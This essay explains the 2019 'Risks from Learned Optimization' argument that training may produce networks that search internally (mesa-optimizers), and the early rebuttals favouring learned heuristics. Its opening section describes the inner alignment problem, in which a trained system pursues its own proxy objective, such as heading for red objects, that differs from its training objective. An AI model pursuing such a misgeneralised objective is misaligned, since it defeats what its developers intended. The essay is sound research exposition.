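# The 2019 argument that learned search compresses well, and its early rebuttals

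## The question and the ideas it rests on

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Engineers choose a task and a way of scoring performance on it, and an automatic training process changes the weights until the network scores well. A good score shows that the network can do the task, but not how it does it. On a hard task, such as playing chess or finding the way through a maze, the network may have stored answers or rules of thumb that it uses when the right situation comes up. Or it may contain a procedure that works out a response on the spot by going through the options and keeping one that does well. AI safety researchers have disagreed since 2019 about which to expect.

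*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, dated 11 June 2019, set off the dispute. In it, Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Scott Garrabrant argued that certain training conditions push networks towards search, and coined the word "mesa-optimization" for the case in which a trained network itself performs optimization. Their argument was theoretical, and they ran no experiments. They expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and called their work speculative. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that studies the safety of advanced AI, supported the research.

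The answer mattered to Hubinger and colleagues because a system that searches has its own objective, the criterion it uses to rank its options. Programmers don't write that criterion. Training selects whatever criterion happens to produce good scores. They give the example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in all the training mazes. In a new maze with blue doors and scattered red objects, the agent might steer competently to the red objects. They called the problem of making the system's own objective match the training objective the "inner alignment problem". They also worried that a system might end up running a powerful optimization procedure that its programmers never intended. They accepted that neither problem is a concern if training is very unlikely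 to produce systems that search and nobody builds them on purpose.

### Training, policies and the base optimizer

Gradient descent is the usual training method. For each weight, it calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the network's error on some examples. It then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. Suppose a network in training outputs "left" at a maze junction where the correct route goes right. Gradient descent calculates how much each weight contributed to "left" and adjusts the weights so that "right" becomes slightly more likely. The procedure doesn't specify whether the network should arrive at "right" by remembering this junction or by tracing where the corridors lead.

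A policy is the rule by which a trained system turns each input into an action or output, however the system implements that rule. For example, a maze policy takes a plan of the maze and the current square and returns the next move. Two networks can have the same policy, making the same move in every situation, but compute those moves in completely different ways.

The base optimizer is the process that selects the network's weights. When engineers train the maze network by gradient descent, gradient descent is the base optimizer, and the score it improves, such as the reward for reaching the exit, is the base objective. If the trained network itself performs search, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer and its internal criterion the mesa-objective. They took "mesa" from Greek as the opposite of "meta", because the second optimizer sits one level below the first. "Mesa-optimizer"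 refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace the earlier phrase "optimization daemons", partly because of its human-like connotations.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates the two levels with an example from biology. Evolution is a kind of base optimizer because it selects organisms for reproductive success. Most organisms, including plants, carry out heuristics that evolution has already selected. Human brains also plan, and they plan for goals that differ from evolution's, as when people decide not to have children. The authors present this as an analogy, and to some extent as proof that such a thing can happen, but they do not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

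### What the 2019 paper means by an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of candidates (outputs, plans, strategies or the like) for those that score high on an objective function that the system itself explicitly represents. Gradient descent meets this definition because it searches possible settings of the weights for ones that score better. So does a route-planning program that considers many routes and returns the quickest.

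A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it runs no algorithm. An observer could describe it as reliably achieving the goal of keeping water in the bottle, but the optimization was done earlier by a human designer, who searched through possible tools for one that would hold water in. *Risks from Learned Optimization* treats ordinary image classifiers the same way. Training has optimized them for low error, but in general they do not perform optimization themselves. On this account, what a system is optimized to do can differ from what it optimizes for, and it may not optimize for anything.

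The bottle cap example comes from Daniel Filan's post *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which credits it to a conversation with Abram Demski. Filan was objecting to definitions on which a system optimizes some quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were absent or did something random. Such a definition implies that the cap optimizes for water staying in the bottle. He admitted that the example was not incredibly compelling, because one can describe a cap more simply as a rigid object of a certain shape, so he added a harder one. His liver is complex and difficult to describe, and without it his bank balance would be much lower, yet it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance. Filan wanted a definition that a person could check by reading an algorithm without running it, but he did not have one to offer.

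Hubinger gave a further reason to look inside the network in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast that Filan hosts. A network with an internal objective and a network with a bundle of heuristics can behave identically on the training tasks and then differ on new ones, so observing behaviour in training cannot distinguish them. To estimate how likely training is to produce each kind, he argued, researchers need to know what each looks like on the inside, and in particular how simple it is. The paper acknowledges a drawback of its definition. It is hard to establish whether a given network is an optimizer, because no general and precise definition of the term exists and researchers have limited means of reading a network's computation from its weights. Other writers have proposed looser and stricter definitions of search.

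### One maze, solved from memory and by search

Suppose the system receives a plan of a maze on a grid of 20 by 20 squares and must output a route from start to finish. The route is 60 moves long.

A lookup table is a policy that stores a separate answer for every input. For this maze, it stores the 60 moves in order. Given the maze's plan, the system finds the matching entry and outputs the moves, without computing anything about corridors or dead ends. If someone moves a single wall and blocks the route, the stored answer no longer works, and the table has no answer for a maze it doesn't contain. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model which learns the output for each input independently will never be a mesa-optimizer.

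Search solves the same maze without having seen it before. One standard procedure marks every square one move from the start, then every square two moves away, and so on until it reaches the finish, from which it traces the route back. Because the procedure extends routes in order of length, the first to reach the finish is also a shortest one. The paper's definition fits this procedure well. The candidates are routes through the maze, the objective is to reach the finish in as few moves as possible, and the procedure selects the route that meets it. If someone moves a wall, the same procedure finds the new route.

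A heuristic falls between the two. It is a learned rule that maps features of a situation to a response without comparing alternatives, such as "if the finish lies to the east and a corridor leads east, take it." A network could learn this rule from many training mazes and apply it to mazes outside the training set, though the rule would fail wherever the eastward corridor was a dead end. Some heuristics never fail within their range. A walker who enters a maze from outside and keeps one hand on the right-hand wall will reach an exit on the outer edge if all the walls join up, though possibly after many dead ends. Hubinger and colleagues mention tic-tac-toe as a game that simple rules solve perfectly, so training need not produce a searcher for it.

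An agent that relies on heuristics can also look purposeful from outside. On AXRP, Hubinger discussed OpenAI Five, a group of agents that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level. The agents behaved as though they were trying to win, but Hubinger suggested that they consisted mostly of heuristics, with perhaps a little search, and had no very coherent objective represented inside them. This was a guess, since nobody had worked out the algorithm from the weights.

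A real system can combine heuristics and search, for example by using heuristics to decide which corridors look promising and searching only among those. Hubinger described people similarly in the same interview. He said they mostly act on heuristics, because running a large search before moving each muscle would take far too much computation, and that they occasionally use deliberate planning to choose or revise those heuristics. He still counted humans as mesa-optimizers, though not as a central example.

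### Size, speed and what training prefers

The maze solutions differ in how much space they take up and how long they take to run. Description length measures the space, as the number of bits needed to write a policy down in some fixed language. Each move in the maze is one of four directions, which takes 2 bits, so the stored route of 60 moves takes 120 bits. A table for a thousand such mazes takes 120,000 bits, plus whatever the system needs to recognise each maze. A short search program might run to 400 characters in an ordinary programming language, which at 8 bits a character is 3,200 bits however many mazes there are. With these illustrative figures, the table is shorter for up to 26 mazes and longer beyond that. The figures depend on the language, however, and the weights of a neural network are a very different language from the ones programmers use.

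The table, though larger, runs faster than the search. It needs only one lookup, while the search may have to visit all 400 squares to find the finish and must start again for every new maze. Hubinger drew the same contrast on AXRP between a very large, fast lookup table and a small, slow optimizer that behaves identically.

Amortization means working out answers during training so that producing them at run time takes little computation. In the maze case, an engineer could run the search once on each of a thousand mazes and store the routes, after which each answer takes only a look-up. The work done in advance can also produce a good heuristic instead of a table of answers. Hubinger and colleagues describe the choice as one about where the optimization happens. The base optimizer can do it in advance by tuning heuristics, or it can in effect delegate it to the trained network, which then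 optimizes afresh for each input.

Often more than one solution fits the training data, and inductive bias is whatever makes a training process produce one of them rather than another that fits equally well. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6 with 8, although infinitely many rules produce the same first three numbers and a different fourth. If a table and a search program both solve all thousand training mazes, their training scores are equal, so the inductive bias of the training process determines which one it produces.

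A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards simple solutions. "Simple" might mean a short program, few weights, or something that matches neither, and a solution that is simple in one sense can be complicated in another. Engineers can introduce the bias deliberately, for instance by penalising large weights, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that it can also arise from the design of the network without any penalty. A process could also have a bias towards solutions that run quickly.

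### Where the two sides part

Hubinger and colleagues argued that training which favours simple solutions, on sufficiently varied tasks, will tend to favour networks that search, because a search procedure is a compact way to represent a complicated policy. Critics began replying within weeks and continued through 2020. They argued that large networks can perform very well using learned heuristics, and that neither a preference for simplicity nor varied tasks will necessarily push them to search at run time.

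Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since a system that counts as searching under a loose definition may fail the strict one from 2019. The rest is about how training works. The two sides made different assumptions about which kind of simplicity gradient descent favours, and about whether a small search program stays small when encoded in a network's weights. They also disagreed about whether a network with limited computation for each output has enough to search, or does better using heuristics that training has already tuned. One side expected varied training tasks to make stored responses impractical, while the other thought variety might simply produce broader heuristics. In 2019 neither side could settle these points by inspecting a trained network to identify its algorithm.

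## The case for learned search

Hubinger and colleagues gave two reasons why training might produce a network that searches. Under the variety argument, training that covers many different situations can tune the network only a little for each one, so a network that works out its own answers has an advantage. Under the compression argument, a search procedure can be a short way to write down a long and complicated policy, and training tends to favour policies that can be written down briefly. People often merge the two arguments, but they rest on different assumptions, so one could fail while the other held.

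### Counting selection in bits

For the variety argument, Hubinger and colleagues measure how much selection has gone into a result using a definition from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Yudkowsky ranks all the possible outcomes by preference, counts those at least as good as the one achieved, and divides by the total. The base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction is the optimization power in bits. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), getting the second-best of eight outcomes is worth 2 bits, because two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least as good. A one-in-a-million result is worth about 20 bits.

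The solution to a maze can also be measured in bits. If a maze has 1,000 junctions, each offering left or right, and only one route reaches the exit, there are 2^1,000 possible routes, and specifying the right one takes 1,000 bits.

Hubinger and colleagues hypothesise that reaching any given level of performance takes some minimum amount of optimization, measured in bits. Guaranteeing that level means narrowing the set of possible policies until every one left performs at least that well. Training can do all of this narrowing in advance, or the network can do part of it at run time. Yudkowsky made a similar point about Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the human world champion in 1997. Its programmers built it once, but the program had to optimize its play separately in each game.

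In 2019 developers typically used far more computation to train a model than to run it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore thought it generally better to do most of the optimization during training, which would produce a network of highly tuned heuristics. So by default, they expected the systems of the time to be similar to what their critics expected. The variety argument concerns how this default changes as the number of different situations grows.

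### The toy model

Suppose that training covers N different instances, such as N mazes, and that each requires a completely distinct policy. The model has three other quantities:

- P is the total optimization power, in bits, that training applies. Hubinger and colleagues take it to be roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the optimization power that the trained network itself applies, at run time, to the instance in front of it.
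- f(x) is the part of P that training must spend to get a network capable of x bits of run-time optimization.

After paying f(x), training has P − f(x) bits left for tuning the network's responses directly. The instances have nothing in common, so training must divide these bits among all N of them. The network, on the other hand, can put all of x into whichever instance it faces. Each instance therefore receives (P − f(x))/N bits from training and x bits from the network. Hubinger and colleagues assume that the base optimizer arrives at the x that makes the sum largest:

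x* = argmax over x of [(P − f(x))/N + x], subject to f(x) ≤ P

Here "argmax" means the value of x at which the expression in brackets is greatest.

To find that value, consider a small increase in x. Each added bit of run-time optimization gives every instance one more bit, but it uses f′(x) bits of optimization from training, where f′(x) is the rate at which f rises. Tuning would have turned those bits into f′(x)/N bits for each instance, so increasing x is worthwhile as long as f′(x) is less than N. If each extra bit of run-time optimization is harder to train than the last, the best x is where f′(x) = N, with two exceptions. If f′(x) is still below N when f(x) reaches P, the best choice is to put all of P into search. If f′(x) already exceeds N at x = 0, the best x is zero.

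Hubinger and colleagues don't specify f or give figures, saying only that x will come to dominate as N increases. For example, if f(x) = x² and P = 10,000 bits, then f′(x) = 2x, so the best x is N/2, up to a cap of 100, where x² uses all 10,000 bits.

| Instances (N) | Best x | Training bits spent on search | Tuning bits per instance | Total per instance | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
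| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 495 | 505 | 500 |
| 200 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 5 |

With two instances, search adds half a bit to 5,000. With 200, it doubles the total. With 2,000, the condition f′(x) = 1/N would call for 1,000 bits of run-time optimization, which would take a million bits of training, so x stays at the cap. Performance in the model falls with variety, from about 5,000 bits to 100 as N grows. Search matters more as N grows only because its contribution doesn't shrink.

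The result depends on how N compares with P. Suppose training applies a million bits instead of 10,000, still with 200 instances. The condition f′(x) = N doesn't contain P, so the best x is still 100, which takes 10,000 bits to reach. The remaining 990,000 bits go into tuning, at 4,950 bits per instance, and search supplies about 2% of each instance's total. With this f, training puts everything into search only if N is at least twice the square root of P.

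Setting f(x) = x² also makes a little search worthwhile at any N, because a very small amount of search takes almost no bits. A real search procedure may need several working parts before it helps at all. If building those parts takes a fixed 2,500 bits on top of x², search in this example no longer increases gradually from small N, and only becomes worthwhile once N passes 100. With 20 instances, the best searching network gets 380 bits per instance, against 500 without search. With 200, it gets about 87, against 50.

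### What the model assumes

Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions". The most important is that each instance needs a completely distinct policy, because this is why training must divide its effort by N. If a rule learned in one maze helps in the next, the effective divisor is smaller than N and training can tune each policy further. Critics later focused on this assumption. N is also vaguely defined. Hubinger and colleagues compare an environment whose high-level features never change but whose low-level details are random with one that has two broad categories of similar instances, and it is unclear which has the larger N. They suggest holding the variety constant at every level but one and asking what happens as that level becomes more varied.

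They also assume that f does not depend on N, because optimization is a general procedure that looks much the same wherever it is applied, so training should need about the same effort to produce it for ten environments as for one. They concede that this can't be exactly true. A network that both solved mazes and played chess would need machinery to generate neighbouring squares and check for the exit, and more machinery to generate legal moves and judge positions. For the model to hold, environments only have to differ more in how much optimization they require than in how hard it is to do optimization in them.

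Yudkowsky's unit measures how small a target someone hit, not how much work it took. A commenter on his post complained that it leaves out the number of trials and depends mostly on the size of the problem. But Hubinger and colleagues tie P to the number of training steps, which is a measure of work. Yudkowsky also accepted that nobody can calculate exact optimization powers for the vast majority of real problems. So researchers can't measure P and f for a real network and calculate how much search to expect. At most, they can use the model to predict whether a change in variety leads to more or less search.

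Hubinger and colleagues conclude from the argument that developers who want to avoid learned search could keep each system's tasks narrow, for instance by building many specialised AI services instead of one general system.

### Chess, shogi and Go

The main support for the variety argument from existing systems is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues presented it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search that its programmers wrote. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, simulates many continuations from the current position. At each step it favours moves that it has rarely tried,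 that the network rates as probable, and that have led to good estimates. AlphaZero then chooses its move according to how often the simulations tried each move.

AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps on each game, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the practice games. Even so, its designers kept the search in the finished player, which examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, or nearly five million in the minute allowed for each move. In 100 games against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. Against Elmo, the champion shogi program, it won 90, drew two and lost eight.

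Hubinger and colleagues concluded that leaving all the optimization to training does not scale in games like chess because of their "diverse, branching nature". Most positions in a long game are new, and a search only has to find a good move for the current position, whereas training has to find heuristics that hold in every position. A deep Q-network estimates the value of each available action and has no built-in search. Hubinger and colleagues add that if someone managed to train one to play chess well, it would plausibly have to learn something like tree search internally. This prediction assumes reasonable limits on computation, since a large enough table could in principle hold a good move for every position.

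The AlphaZero results show that search is useful in these games. They don't show that gradient descent will produce search, because the programmers supplied both the search and the rules of the game. The results are also good evidence that learned heuristics are powerful. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second, nearly 900 times as many as AlphaZero, and didn't win a game. Silver and colleagues attribute this to AlphaZero's network, which directed the search towards the most promising lines.

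The training method also moves work from search into the network, a form of amortization. After each practice game, gradient descent adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to those the search produced. Hubinger and colleagues themselves note that built-in search may reduce the need for a network to learn its own.

### Evolution, plants and animals

Hubinger and colleagues also use the model to extend their analogy with evolution. Organisms face an enormous range of situations, so N is very large, and evolution has to spread its selection across all of them. They argue that the policies evolution tunes directly, such as those of plants, must therefore be very simple. Animals with nervous systems can behave in more complicated ways because they do some of the optimization themselves, using information from their surroundings as it arrives. On this account, humans far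 outperform other species, especially in unfamiliar environments, because they can find good policies for situations that evolution never prepared them for.

This fits the formula, but it doesn't explain why most organisms get by without search. Plants live in the same varied world as animals, so if variety were enough, the model would predict search in far more organisms. Plausible explanations include the energy a brain consumes and how few options a plant has because it cannot move, but the formula leaves out these factors. The analogy is therefore weak evidence about how often a selection process produces searchers.

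Hubinger was even warier in his 2021 interview on AXRP. He warned that thinking too much about evolution can easily lead people astray, because humans are not machine learning models. He kept the example because humans are the only known case of a training process producing a highly intelligent system. He and his co-authors had already noted that evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, while gradient descent sets a network's weights directly.

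### Search as compression

The compression argument begins with a task that needs a complicated policy, and it applies even if training effort is not spread thinly. Hubinger and colleagues say that base optimizers generally favour less complex algorithms, so a policy with a shorter description has an advantage over a longer one that performs equally well. One way to shorten a policy is to use general features of the task instead of memorising an output for each input. Search does this, because the weights need to hold only a method for finding good outputs. If the network can also discover at run time which features of its surroundings matter, the weights don't have to hold that information either.

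Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a single maze. The route through the maze of 1,000 two-way junctions takes 1,000 bits to store. If a general maze solver takes 3,000 bits, an invented figure, it is shorter than the stored routes once there are at least four such mazes, much as with the 60-move mazes earlier. It is also shorter for a single maze with more than 3,000 junctions, because only the total number of junctions matters. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a base optimizer selecting for short programs might produce a network that can solve any maze, even though its training contained only one.

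Some tasks have nothing to compress. Hubinger and colleagues mention a classifier trained on random noise. Suppose an engineer labels 10,000 images "cat" or "dog" by tossing a coin for each. The labels contain 10,000 bits, and there is almost certainly no rule that would shorten them. There are so few short descriptions that fewer than one in 500 of the possible labellings has a description even ten bits shorter than the full list. A network that gets all the labels right must in effect store them.

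Chess, shogi and Go have a vast number of positions, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that a single strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works well in all of them. In AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues used the same short search program for all three games, with almost no changes to its settings. However, they had to train a separate network for each game to supply the heuristics, and a network's weights take up far more room than the search program. A fair comparison would therefore be between search with its heuristics and heuristics alone.

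The argument also needs a premise connecting short procedures to search in particular. Hubinger and colleagues describe a searching network as one example of a compressed policy, and there are others. The right-hand-wall rule for mazes, for example, is much shorter than a program that compares routes, so a preference for short descriptions would favour that rule wherever it performs well enough. That preference would favour search only where no simpler rule performs well enough, or where the task also rewards something the simple rule can't do, such as finding the shortest route.

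Hubinger and colleagues thought it fairly plausible that a base optimizer looking for the shortest source code would find an optimizer, but said the case was less clear for realistic training methods. They expected a network's limited size to create some pressure towards short descriptions, because getting the most performance from a fixed number of weights favours compact solutions. They also expected a penalty on running time to work against search.

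### Where the two arguments diverge

The two arguments lead to different predictions for a single long maze. In the toy model, with one instance and f(x) = x², the best x is half a bit, which is almost no search, because training can focus entirely on one route. Under the compression argument, the same maze favours a general solver once the route is long enough.

Suppose 10,000 images are labelled by coin toss. If each image counts as an instance, then N is 10,000 and every instance needs its own answer, so the formula puts all the training effort into search. But search needs some way to tell a good candidate from a bad one, and nothing in an image indicates how the coin fell. Hubinger and colleagues avoid this result because they describe a diverse environment as one in which finding a good policy takes a great deal of computation in advance, but much less once the particular instance is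 known. With random labels, knowing the instance doesn't help. So a large number of distinct instances favours search only if each one contains the information needed to solve it.

The two arguments also lead to different advice for developers who want to avoid learned search. Narrowing the tasks should help according to the variety argument, but it might not according to the compression argument, because one narrow task can still require a very complicated policy.

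### Hubinger's restatement in 2021

On AXRP, Hubinger relied mainly on compression. Variety matters in the toy model because it spreads training effort thinly, but in his interview argument it matters because complex and general environments require a policy that depends on the details of each situation. Such a policy would be very long if written out in full, but it might have a short description as a search. He thought training was unlikely to find a lookup table that behaved like a searcher, because the table would have to store the results of complicated optimization, including results for situations outside training.

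He also made a new claim, that more training computation should make search more likely if search is simple. He based this on an observed effect called double descent. As training goes on, a network's errors on new examples first fall, then rise as it begins to fit the peculiarities of its training data, but they can fall again if training continues after the network fits that data perfectly. Hubinger explained this by proposing that brief training yields the first solution that fits, while longer training selects a simpler one from the many that fit. He expected more computation at run time to also make search more likely, since it makes search more powerful. He added that developers generally didn't train far beyond the point of a perfect fit.

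In the toy model, when the number of instances is fixed, additional training goes into tuning and the share of search falls. Only the double descent explanation implies that more training makes search more likely. The two arguments do not contradict each other, because the toy model includes no preference for simplicity and the double descent explanation includes no division of effort among instances.

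Hubinger extended the case to language models, which learn to predict how a text continues. He suggested that considering and evaluating several possible continuations would be a useful and compact strategy, since people also search for the right word when they write. He thought search was less likely in language models than in systems trained to act over many steps, but not unlikely.

Hubinger, when asked in what sense search would be simple for a neural network, said he didn't know. He guessed that a basic search would not be hard to encode, especially in networks with many layers or a memory that persists between steps. As a theoretical measure of simplicity, he used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, and he cited research connecting it to the functions that networks tend to learn. But no method can compute it in general, and he said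 he had no really strong results showing that search is simple for a network. When Filan asked how often trained networks were mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said he had no idea, and guessed that most were not.

### Wentworth's stronger version

John Wentworth made the most ambitious form of the argument in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022). Hubinger and colleagues had argued that training might favour some internal optimizer, and Wentworth argued for one that accepts goals as inputs. He defined general-purpose search as a process that takes any problem from a fairly wide class and returns a plan that solves it. He called this property retargetability, since the same process can serve a new goal. For example, a route finder is retargetable if it works between any two cities, but not if it finds only the way from Los Angeles to Seattle.

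Wentworth argued that training favours compact policies because there are more ways to build them. Suppose, for illustration, that a network has 100 weights and each can take ten values. A compact policy that fixes 30 weights and leaves 70 free corresponds to 10^70 different networks, while a less compact policy that fixes 60 corresponds to 10^40. Training is therefore more likely to find a network of the first kind. If training also presents a wide variety of problems, the network needs to be general, and Wentworth expected compactness to favour a few general components over many specialised ones.

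Wentworth then argued that the recursive structure of problem-solving favours retargetable search, which can take any goal. The 2019 paper had not given this reason. Solving a hard problem usually means solving smaller ones. To plan the drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route finder looks for routes to places in between, such as Sacramento, and finding each of these routes is a smaller problem of the same kind. A retargetable search can call itself on each part with a new start and finish. A search with a fixed goal would need a separate mechanism for every kind of subproblem, which takes more space.

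Splitting a problem up also answers the objection that search is hopelessly slow. Wentworth thought many critics pictured search as generating complete plans at random and discarding the bad ones. A plan with ten independent choices and ten options for each has ten billion possible versions, but a planner that settles the choices one at a time considers only 100 options. In his example, a busy person planning a trip to the grocery store first finds a free slot in the calendar, which rules out most plans, and then chooses a shop near wherever they will be.

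The remaining difficulty, which AlphaZero illustrates, is that efficient search depends on heuristics, and these may take a lot of space. Wentworth replied that general methods exist for generating heuristics. The best understood is problem relaxation, which means ignoring some of a problem's constraints, solving the easier version, and using its solution as a guide to the original. In a maze, for example, a solver can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit to estimate how promising each square is. The solver doesn't have to store this heuristic, because a short rule produces it. Wentworth also observed that heuristics often depend on the environment but not on the goal. Straight-line distance is a useful guide for road trips between almost any two cities, so one stored heuristic can serve many goals.

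A short program can generate some heuristics by relaxation, but this doesn't establish that they are good enough for a game like chess, where AlphaZero needed a trained network to judge positions. Wentworth also offered no evidence from a trained network. His main example was a colleague whose jobs over two years ranged from finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice to moderating online debates. He cited this range as evidence that people can take on almost arbitrary goals.

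Replies to Wentworth's post both added to the case and attacked it. Thane Ruthenis argued that agents in the real world often face new problems whose answers they could not have memorised, and that if failure is fatal, this creates direct pressure towards general problem-solving, on top of any preference for compact policies. Wentworth agreed that his post had missed this.

Ivan Vendrov, who had earlier argued that gradient descent does not select for inner search, partly changed his mind. He accepted that general methods for generating heuristics were a strong reason to expect learned search. He thought the argument from recursion held only for networks that can run the same computation repeatedly, which excluded the transformer architecture behind most language models. He still rejected the argument from compactness because he thought training favours small weights rather than short descriptions.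 He also argued that if most of a network's weights were free to vary, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, by a factor of ten to 100. In practice, he said, performance fell sharply once a model was shrunk by about half.

Lucius Bushnaq replied that having half of the directions free would already make a solution very easy to find. He added that the free directions might be combinations of many weights, in which case engineers could not simply delete individual weights. He also had some mathematics suggesting that small weights and short descriptions might be nearly the same thing. Vendrov answered that his view depended on whether the two exert roughly equivalent pressure.

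## The case for learned heuristics

Most of the objections to learned search date from the same weeks as the argument. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues began publishing their paper online as a series of five posts on 31 May 2019, eleven days before the date on the paper. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the second post, contained the variety and compression arguments. Readers disputed both in a long exchange of comments, and one commenter raised most of the objections. This critic expected trained networks to become very capable, but thought a large enough collection of learned heuristics could make them so.

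### What search depends on

The variety argument depends on search handling situations that never came up in training. The critic replied that search generalizes well only when the system can accurately determine its options, the consequences of each, and the value of those consequences. The critic thought it "extremely unclear" that a trained network could do this well enough.

A maze solver has an easy task because its plan shows every wall. Its options are the open squares next to the current one, each move has an obvious result, and the best route is the shortest. Planning a drive across a real city is harder. The program's map may lack a side street, it can't predict that a bridge will close at noon, and its programmers may have misjudged how much an early arrival is worth compared with a safer road. However many routes it compares, it will return the best one for an inaccurate model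 of the city.

Small errors also add up over a long plan. If a system predicts the result of each step correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will predict a whole 20-step plan correctly only about 36% of the time. Replanning after every step reduces the problem, because the system can start from what actually happened, but each new plan still relies on forecasts. A heuristic that responds to the current situation needs no forecast at run time.

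The network also has to learn its model of the environment during training. In an unfamiliar situation, that model may fail for the same reason a heuristic would, because training never covered anything similar. Neither search nor heuristics therefore has an automatic advantage in new situations. The co-author who replied to the critic addressed the points about chess but not this one. Abram Demski's essay on selection and control, which the critic cited, raises similar difficulties.

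### Games with and without a simulator

Chess meets the critic's conditions almost perfectly. AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules, so its search could compute exactly which position any sequence of moves would produce. The critic thought this explained why the built-in search generalized correctly, and said it was unclear what would happen if AlphaZero had to learn the rules as well.

OpenAI Five and DeepMind's AlphaStar played the complicated video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II without using AlphaZero's approach. The critic quoted the paper's own statement that, for these systems, it had proved "generally favorable" for training to do most of the optimization.

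This evidence is suggestive at best. Both games run in real time and hide much of the map from each player, so engineers had other reasons to leave search out. The networks could also have learned to search without a built-in search, and the critic acknowledged that someone could believe both systems contained a learned search that nobody could see. Hubinger seems not to have believed this of OpenAI Five, since he guessed in 2021 that its agents were mostly heuristics.

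The critic and the paper's author also disagreed about chess, though neither could check their claims. The critic expected AlphaZero to remain very good if engineers switched off the search after training, and to keep improving with a larger network and more computation. The author replied that the network alone was probably about as strong as an International Master, a title held by very strong human players, and so not superhuman. The author also suspected that the network already did some search internally and would have to do more to match the full program.

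The critic thought that training with something like all the world's computing resources could produce a very large bundle of heuristics that played chess well. For any particular computing budget, they expected the best player to combine learned heuristics with a small search added by programmers. AlphaZero already has roughly this design. If the critic was right, search can be useful in chess without training needing to produce it.

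### A matter of degree, or of size

The author answered that the disagreement was "just a question of degree". In a sufficiently diverse environment, a network can do pretty well with heuristics alone, better with some optimization, and better still with more. On this view, the dispute is about how well a system must perform, and how closely its computation must resemble a tree search, before the label applies.

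The critic rejected this reading. They claimed that a large enough bundle of heuristics can reach "arbitrary levels of performance" on its own, even if a hand-written search would improve any particular system. They also predicted that if a current model does perform something like a tree search, a larger model from the same training process might not.

The critic gave no reason for the prediction, but one follows from the post they were criticizing. If a network's limited size favours compact policies, as Hubinger and colleagues expected, then a larger network has less need of a compact procedure because it has room for more heuristics. The same post also gives a reason to expect the opposite, which is that a larger network can represent a wider range of algorithms and so is more likely to be able to represent a search that training can find. Hubinger's 2021 view that more run-time computation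 favours search also supports this expectation, since larger networks normally use more of it.

Researchers could in principle settle this by training networks of several sizes on one task and checking each for search, but in 2019 they had no reliable way to recognise search.

Hubinger and colleagues also described an obstacle to learning search that supports the critic's case. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, so it can miss an excellent network if all the similar networks perform badly. They call a solution "reachable" if a path of fairly steady improvement leads to it. A maze network can learn heuristics one at a time, since a rule for avoiding dead ends one square deep already helps, and a rule for deeper ones helps a little more. A search has to list the possible moves, predict their results, keep track of what it has tried and compare routes. A network with only half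 of these abilities may solve no more mazes than before.

Hubinger and colleagues accepted that training might need to put a significant part of an optimization algorithm in place before performance improves at all. How much this matters depends on how well training can get past stretches with no improvement, and on whether the parts are useful separately. For example, a network might use predictions of a move's result in a heuristic long before it compares whole routes, in which case training could arrive at search more gradually.

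### A game that seems to need search

Another commenter on the post by Hubinger and colleagues thought the claim about arbitrary performance had to be false for at least some tasks, and invented a game to show it. The game uses SHA-256, a standard function that turns text of any length into a string of 256 bits, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a shortcut for predicting the result. Two players take turns, and the game goes as follows:

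1. The game starts with an empty string.
2. The player whose turn it is adds either "A" or "B" to the end of the string.
3. The string's SHA-256 hash replaces the string, and the turn passes to the other player.
4. After ten turns, player 1 wins if the first bit of the string is 1, and player 2 wins if it is 0.

If player 1 opens with "A", the new string begins 559aead0 in hexadecimal; if player 1 opens with "B", it begins df7e70e5. Neither string shows who is winning. To find out, a player has to follow the possible continuations to the end. Ten turns with two choices each can go 1,024 ways, and working them all out takes 2,046 hashes. The player then reasons backwards from the last turn, assuming that the opponent will also choose whichever letter leads to their own win. A chess program searches a tree of moves in the same way, except that chess is too big to search to the end.

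Heuristics work when similar situations call for similar responses. In this game, two strings that differ by a single character can have different winners, so experience with one is no help in judging the other.

The two-player version always starts from the same empty string, so player 2 can face only 682 positions, and one bit is enough to store the reply to each. A 682-bit table almost certainly takes less space than a program that computes SHA-256, so even a preference for short descriptions would favour the table here.

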